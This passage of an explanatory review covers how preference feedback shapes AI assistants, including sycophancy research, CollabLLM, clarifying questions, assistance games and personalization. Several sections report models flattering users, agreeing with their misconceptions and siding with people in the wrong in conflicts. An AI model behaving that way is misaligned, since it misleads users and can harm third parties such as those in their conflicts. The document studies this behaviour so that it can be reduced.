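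To find out whether people's preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict from those features which answer the person had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

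Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of the labelers' choices. Labelers also favoured truthful answers. No single feature, including agreement, changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but the email example shows that a preference this small can have a large effect after training.

When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, some forms of sycophancy became less common. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and demonstrations probably contributed.

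In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates how much the model favored agreement, since the bare correction may have scored lower because it gave no explanation. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of answers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions, so the agreeable answers didn't flatter them. Their errors show that false answers can persuade people, not that people like to hear their own views repeated.

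Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreement in three datasets, separating appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as though they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to a public website who compare two models' answers. Community Alignment contains comparisons from people in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

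A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
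| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them because they generally prefer agreement. A reward model could still learn a general link between agreement and approval from the cases where the user was right, and then reward agreement with claims that need correcting.

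Chatbot Arena's voters are the closest of the three groups to ChatGPT's users, because they are real users rather than paid workers. They favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement could do the most harm. But that result may come from little more than a hundred comparisons, and the three datasets differ in their prompts as well as their judges.

The same study found support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

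### What flattery does to people

Comparison data show what people choose, but not whether the choice is good for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,405 participants in the United States.

They first checked how common the behaviour was in 11 models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer of each post did behave badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

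In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the writer of one of four such posts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint explains that the researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points on those scales:

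| Outcome | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattered participants were more convinced that they were right, less willing to apologise or make amends, and happier with the advice. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it but didn't significantly reduce its influence.

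Each participant saw only one version of the model, so nobody chose the flattering one over another. The design resembles a thumbs rating, where the user also judges one answer alone. Adding this kind of score to a reward would have favoured the flattering version in all three experiments.

It is less clear that the flattering model served people worse. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had already judged the writer to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real conflicts. The critical version of GPT-4o condemned people's behaviour whatever they had done, so some of its users may have decided to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore measure the difference between flattery and criticism, which is probably larger than the difference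 between flattery and balanced advice. They also measure only what people intended straight after the conversation, not what they later did.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time. But the study found no increase in their intellectual humility or their connection to the people in their lives, both typical benefits of support from other people. It also found that what participants said they wanted from an AI differed from what the sycophantic one gave them.

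### The case for better feedback

That gap is between how much a person likes an answer on first reading (immediate approval) and what the same person would choose after reflecting and learning how things turned out (considered preference). On one view of the GPT-4o incident, users' preferences were a good target, but OpenAI measured them badly by asking too soon and asking only whether people liked the answer.

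The model's withdrawal supports this view. Although users in the trial had seemed happy, feedback from users helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the model, so users could recognise the problem after a few days with it. In the April post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release.

A more specific question may also get a better answer. In the preprint, participants described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many apparently didn't notice the flattery. But people can notice it when asked directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate chatbots on qualities such as uncritical agreement, and they scored chatbots built to flatter 2.32 standard deviations higher than the others. If the ratings of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, a random rating of a flattering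 chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the other kind about 95% of the time. Those chatbots were designed to differ, and milder flattery would be harder to spot.

The question also affects which answers reward models favor. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Claude 2's reward model then picked less sycophantic answers, with no new training data. The near-zero preference for agreement in Community Alignment also suggests that developers can collect comparisons that don't reward flattery, though its different prompts may explain part of that result.

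### The case against approval as a target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published before the incident, argues instead that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the target at all, however well they measure them. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is evidence, which can be poor, of what matters to someone. Preferences also depend on context and change over time. They can change because a person has learned something, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment.

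In their view, a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and the people it affects should agree on those standards. A good assistant is uncertain about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and puts the user's values ahead of an immediate request when the two conflict. It also respects other people, so it might talk an angry user out of harming someone.

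Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that RLHF already works partly in this way, because labelers who judge whether an answer is truthful or harmless are applying a standard rather than reporting their own preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this argument and also objects that the labelers' judgements stay fixed after collection while users and the world change. By this account, adding thumbs ratings was a step backwards because it replaced some judgements of whether an answer was good with reports of whether it was pleasing.

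Whether this works better than improving the feedback depends on the user. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister, and a model tells her that she did nothing wrong. A week later, she might realize that her sister had a point and regret taking the advice. A delayed rating would record her regret, and a reward for the whole conversation might too, so better feedback would be enough in her case.

But the advice might also have convinced her. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came away more certain that they were right, and someone in that state may still approve of the advice a week later. Her delayed rating would then repeat the error. As a partial solution, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider aiming for what she would want if she were better informed. This gives the right answer in principle, but no developer can collect ratings from a better-informed version of her. Someone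 has to judge what she would say, and that requires some idea of what good advice is.

She might also know all the facts and still want to hear that she was right. More accurate feedback from her would only confirm that she wants flattery, and her sister, who is also harmed by it, gives no rating. An objection to flattering her has to appeal to something other than her preferences, such as her sister's interests or what an adviser ought to do.

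However, a standard doesn't remove the need for feedback. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. This didn't prevent the release, because OpenAI had no test that measured whether the model complied. Teaching a standard to a model also takes many judgements of particular answers, and Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes misjudged answers even when nobody was flattering them.

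Users also disagree about what the standard should be. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who complained that its constant praise made its feedback meaningless, and some who lost motivation when they realised their confidence rested on flattery. Others valued the validation and said it had improved their mental health. A strict rule against reassurance could harm them, and a company that writes the rule alone decides for every user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such standards. OpenAI's April post goes only as far as saying that the company was exploring broader, democratic feedback.

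Better user ratings might have exposed the problem before the release, but OpenAI would still have had to decide what to do when users' approval conflicted with its testers' judgement. In May, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good, so users' approval still counts as evidence about a model but is no longer enough to justify releasing it.

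## CollabLLM: when answering the request as stated fails the user

Users who give thumbs ratings and labelers who compare answers usually judge one answer at a time, before anyone has used it. This can favour flattery, and also complete answers to requests that were too vague to answer well.

Suppose someone asks for a post about optimism. They might want a personal essay, an item for a company newsletter or a summary of psychological research, and the assistant can't tell which from the request. If the three are equally likely and the assistant writes full drafts until one is of the right kind, the user has to read

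$$\frac{1+2+3}{3} = 2$$

drafts on average, and explain what is wrong with the rejected ones. If the assistant first asks what the post is for, the user answers one question and reads one draft. But a labeler who compares only the first replies sees a finished post next to a question, and may well choose the post. Instruction finetuning doesn't avoid the problem, because it teaches a model to ask questions only if labelers write questions as demonstrations.

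In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take the rest of the conversation into account. When a user was writing about optimism, the model asked what tone they wanted and suggested adding anecdotes, while a conventionally trained model just carried out each request.

### Scoring a reply by what follows

Wu and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini played the user and had a goal, such as a finished article, that the assistant couldn't see. The researchers told it to make vague requests at first and to make occasional mistakes. For each candidate reply, they simulated up to two further turns, did this three times, and averaged the scores of the resulting conversations. If $t$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal, the reply's multiturn-aware reward is

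$$\text{MR}(t \mid g) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[R^*(t \cup f \mid g)\big], \qquad R^* \approx S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + E.$$

Here $S$ measures how well the final result meets the goal, $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $E$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.5. The researchers then trained the model on these rewards with PPO or DPO.

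In one CollabLLM example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama model writes a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. CollabLLM first asks about the user's requirements. A language model that judged only the helpfulness of the first reply preferred the complete function. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the questions, because they led to a program that passed every test.

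Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the complete function leads to a faulty program after 1,600 tokens, with an engagement score of 0.3. Its reward is $0 - 0.8 + 0.3 = -0.5$. If the questions lead to a working program after 1,200 tokens, with an engagement score of 0.7, their reward is $1 - 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.1$.

### Results with simulated and real users

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on 100 articles, 600 programming problems and 200 mathematics problems, again with a simulated user. They compared it with the original Llama model, both with and without a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The table gives the results for the version trained with online DPO. BLEU measures how much the wording of a document overlaps with the article the simulated user had in mind.

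| Measure | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1, prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, code | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The paper summarises these results as an 18.5% gain in task performance and a 46.3% gain in interactivity over the best baselines. Both figures are averages of relative gains, and in absolute terms the task scores rose by two to four points. In mathematics, CollabLLM solved 33 of the 200 problems and the prompted model solved 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper also calculates the interactivity gain for mathematics against the weaker of the two baselines. Using the stronger one lowers the average interactivity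 gain to about 44%.

CollabLLM's training reward also included a rating similar to the interactivity score. A language model assigned that score, giving its top rating to assistants that ask all the relevant questions. The large gains in interactivity therefore show that the training changed the model's behaviour, but not that users benefited.

A comparison of reward schemes on the document task gives better evidence that the simulated future turns help. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same measures (task success, length and engagement) but scored only the immediate reply. It did worse than the models trained with simulated future turns.

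They also had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Among CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated the finished document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. CollabLLM's users also took 10.4% less time, and the paper reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction overall. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another said that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information they had already given.

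These users were real people, but every conversation had to last at least eight turns. Users who were happy with the first draft couldn't stop there, so the study probably understates the advantage of a direct answer. It also left out a model trained on immediate rewards, so only the simulations test the effect of looking ahead.

Asking questions has a cost when the request is clear. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, compared with 90.4%. If $a$ is the share of questions that are ambiguous, CollabLLM makes the right choice more often overall only if

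$$36.6\,a > 18.1\,(1-a), \quad\text{which means}\quad a > 0.33.$$

If a user's requests are mostly clear, the training would make the assistant worse at deciding when to ask questions, unless a wrong guess does much more harm than a needless question.

### Ranking the same questions in two ways

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, more clearly isolated the value of looking ahead to later turns. Given an ambiguous question about football, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini each assumed one meaning of the word. Zhang and colleagues suspect that preference data encourages this, because labelers see only the conversation so far and find it hard to judge what a clarifying question will achieve.

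They propose that labelers answer the clarifying question, see the model's next response, and then judge whether they got what they wanted. If $k$ people ask the same question, person $i$ expects the answer $y_i$, and the model eventually gives that person $\hat{y}_i$, the first reply scores

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

If three of five people mean American football and two mean soccer, the best single answer scores 3/5, while a question that separates the two groups can score 5/5. A direct answer wins ties, so asking has no advantage when all five people mean the same thing.

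The researchers simulated these labelers using Google search queries that several people had answered. They finetuned models on clarifying questions written by GPT-4, then sampled several questions for each query from them and ran DPO on pairs of these questions. Every run used the same pairs, but the researchers ranked them either with an ordinary reward model or by the outcome of the simulated conversation. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the final answers match the expected ones.

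| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned to answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Finetuned to ask first | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Same, then DPO with a reward model's rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Same, then DPO with rankings by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Demonstrations of clarifying questions alone produced much of the improvement. The reward model, which other researchers had trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models. Ranking the same questions by outcome improved all three. Both sets of data compared two replies, so preference training can miss what users want simply because the replies are judged too early.

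However, some of the gain may come from the simulated user. Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3, although these questions needed no clarification. GPT-4 played the user in the tests and knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained that answer, but other replies could still have given hints.

The models in the table that ask a clarifying question before answering always ask one. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to choose between asking and answering, it scored only 24.3. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choices.

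### Treating the request as evidence

CollabLLM learns from simulated conversations which replies tend to lead to good outcomes. Another approach is to make the assistant explicitly uncertain about the user's goal and have it treat everything the user does as evidence about that goal.

In the example of the post about optimism, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants a personal essay and a 30% chance that they want a newsletter item. Suppose also that the right kind of post is worth 1 to the user, the wrong kind is worth 0, and being asked a question first reduces that value by $c$. Writing the essay immediately is then worth 0.7 on average, and asking first is worth $1 - c$, so the assistant should ask if $c$ is below 0.3. If the user has mentioned "our staff" and the probability of a newsletter item has risen to 95%, the assistant should ask only if $c$ is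 below 0.05.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this approach in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. The human and the assistant are two players who share a reward, but only the human knows the parameters $\theta$ that define it. Both try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{R}; \theta)\right],$$

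where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later rewards.

According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that behaviour which is optimal for a person acting alone is suboptimal in this game. The best solution may require the human to teach and the assistant to learn actively. The best demonstration of a task isn't always the most informative one about what the person wants.

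In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, not their approval. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this removes the incentive to deceive people into giving good ratings and gives the assistant a reason to resolve its uncertainty.

### Building houses with an unknown plan

Earlier researchers had solved only very small assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The human player sees the plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

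The researchers first tried PPO. Early in training, the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were mostly wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero divides the task between a neural network, which predicts the plan and the human's next actions from what has happened so far, and a search procedure, which uses those predictions to compare possible moves.

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant by imitation. They trained a network to predict a simulated human's actions without seeing the plan, then finetuned it on recordings of an expert player helping people build. When they tested both assistants with a simulated human, the results were:

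| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Blocks the human placed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Finetuned on the expert's actions | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real players gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the finetuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the rest.

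This is a striking result against imitation, but the finetuned assistant had few demonstrations to imitate. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions, and the expert took part in only half of them. AssistanceZero, by contrast, could practise with a simulated human as often as its developers' resources allowed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well imitation would do with thousands of demonstrations.

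It also leaves out RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and that a labeler could hardly judge whether a step left was more useful than a step up. A clarifying question is similarly hard to judge before anyone has answered it.

Laidlaw and colleagues have only proposed applying the method to language models. They suggest describing many tasks in words, having one language model play a person with one of these tasks, and having another judge whether the conversation completed it. CollabLLM's training already resembles this, although it doesn't compute probabilities for the user's possible goals. In both, the simulated user has a fixed goal from the start. But a person writing about optimism may only discover what they want to say after reading a draft, in which case a full answer can be more useful than a clarifying question.

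### When users want different things

An assistant that asks a user questions can learn what that user wants, whereas an ordinary reward model combines the choices of many labelers, who stand in for users, into one score.

Suppose 60% of people always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The Bradley-Terry model then scores short answers higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, and a policy that only maximises the score will always give short answers. As a result, 40% of people are served badly every time, even though the reward model predicts the 60/40 split exactly.

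A strong KL penalty doesn't solve this. If the reference policy gives short and long answers equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy gives short answers 60% of the time. The chance that a random user gets the length they prefer is then

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52,$$

which is lower than with short answers alone. The policy now reproduces the variety in the population but doesn't match its answers to people. To do better than 60%, it needs information about who is asking.

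With more than two options, the pooled score can also go against the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to a mixed population in effect ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

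Say that 60% of people like short answers best, then medium, then long, while 40% like medium best, then long, then short. If labelers compare every pair equally often, the average win rates are:

| Answer | Against the first alternative | Against the second alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% against medium | 60% against long | 60% |
| Medium | 40% against short | 100% against long | 70% |
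| Long | 40% against short | 0% against medium | 20% |

The reward model ranks the medium answer first, although most people prefer the short one to either alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as selecting a compromise that no group strongly objects to. That may be reasonable for a text everyone has to share, such as a public notice, but it makes less sense for a chatbot, which can give each person a different answer.

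*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that averaging may also hide rare but important preferences, and that labelers who understand the rule could manipulate the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says DPO doesn't help, because it removes the separate reward model without providing any theory of whose preferences count.

One alternative is to give each person their own reward function. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry model but writes person $i$'s score as

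$$r_i(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top \theta_i,$$

where $\phi$ describes features of the answer, such as its length, and $\theta_i$ is how much that person values each feature. The study investigates whether a single model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. Two people can then get opposite scores for the same short answer.

### Whether models follow a stated preference

Users can also tell the assistant what they like. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) used the PrefEval benchmark to test whether this works. In one example, a user says that they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The benchmark has 1,000 such pairs of a preference and a question, with each preference expressed in three ways. The researchers chose questions where an ordinary good answer would probably violate the preference, and inserted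 unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

Most of the models fell below 10% accuracy after only ten turns. On questions about restaurants for travellers, Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
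| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, Gemini could find and use the preference but rarely did so without a reminder. Finetuning on PrefEval improved the results, including in conversations longer than those used in training, so following an individual's preferences is another skill that models can learn from suitable examples.

These models date from 2024, and results from newer tests are more mixed. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) found that versions of GPT-5 reached 40% to 55% accuracy when inferring preferences from indirect cues. Across all the models tested, accuracy was lower for preferences that ran against stereotypes, which suggests that the models partly relied on what people like the user usually want. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on 1,300 preferences of invented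 users. Performance still dropped as conversations got longer and users expressed their preferences less directly.

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests separately whether chatbots remember a user's preferences and whether they act on them. In one example, a user asks a chatbot to polish an email that mentions their peanut allergy. When the user later asks for a Thai dish, the chatbot suggests pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. For each of 1,000 preferences, the researchers asked one question to test recall and set one task where the preference should have affected the answer. They tested 16 systems, some of which used separate software to store and retrieve facts about the user.

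Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it recalled. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of them without separate memory software and 54.6% with Mem0, a program that extracts individual facts from conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% of preferences that users stated outright, but only 56.1% of those that came up in passing, as in the email. Systems were least likely to act on preferences related to health and therapy, where ignoring them could do the most harm.

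Models also make the opposite mistake of applying a preference where it is irrelevant. In one setting in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while models did so only 6% to 38% of the time. The more capable models were worse at this. A reminder to consider the user's preferences might fix the New Orleans answer but spoil others, such as by steering an answer about American history away from jazz.

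### Goals in the developers' specifications

Like OpenAI with its Model Spec, Anthropic publishes a standard for its models' behaviour, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses directly in training its Claude models. In its announcement, Anthropic says the document explains what it means for Claude to be helpful and gives advice on trade-offs such as balancing honesty with compassion. Anthropic also calls the constitution the final authority on Claude's behaviour and says all other training should be consistent with it.

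OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes the words of a request from its purpose. OpenAI (2025) illustrates one risk with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Similarly, in an assistance game, a question is worth more when a wrong guess would do more harm. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI also asks models to work "to understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

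OpenAI acknowledges that its default guidelines won't suit every user, and lets users and developers override most of them. Someone in the 40% who prefer long answers can therefore ask for them, but will benefit only if the model still follows that preference in later conversations.
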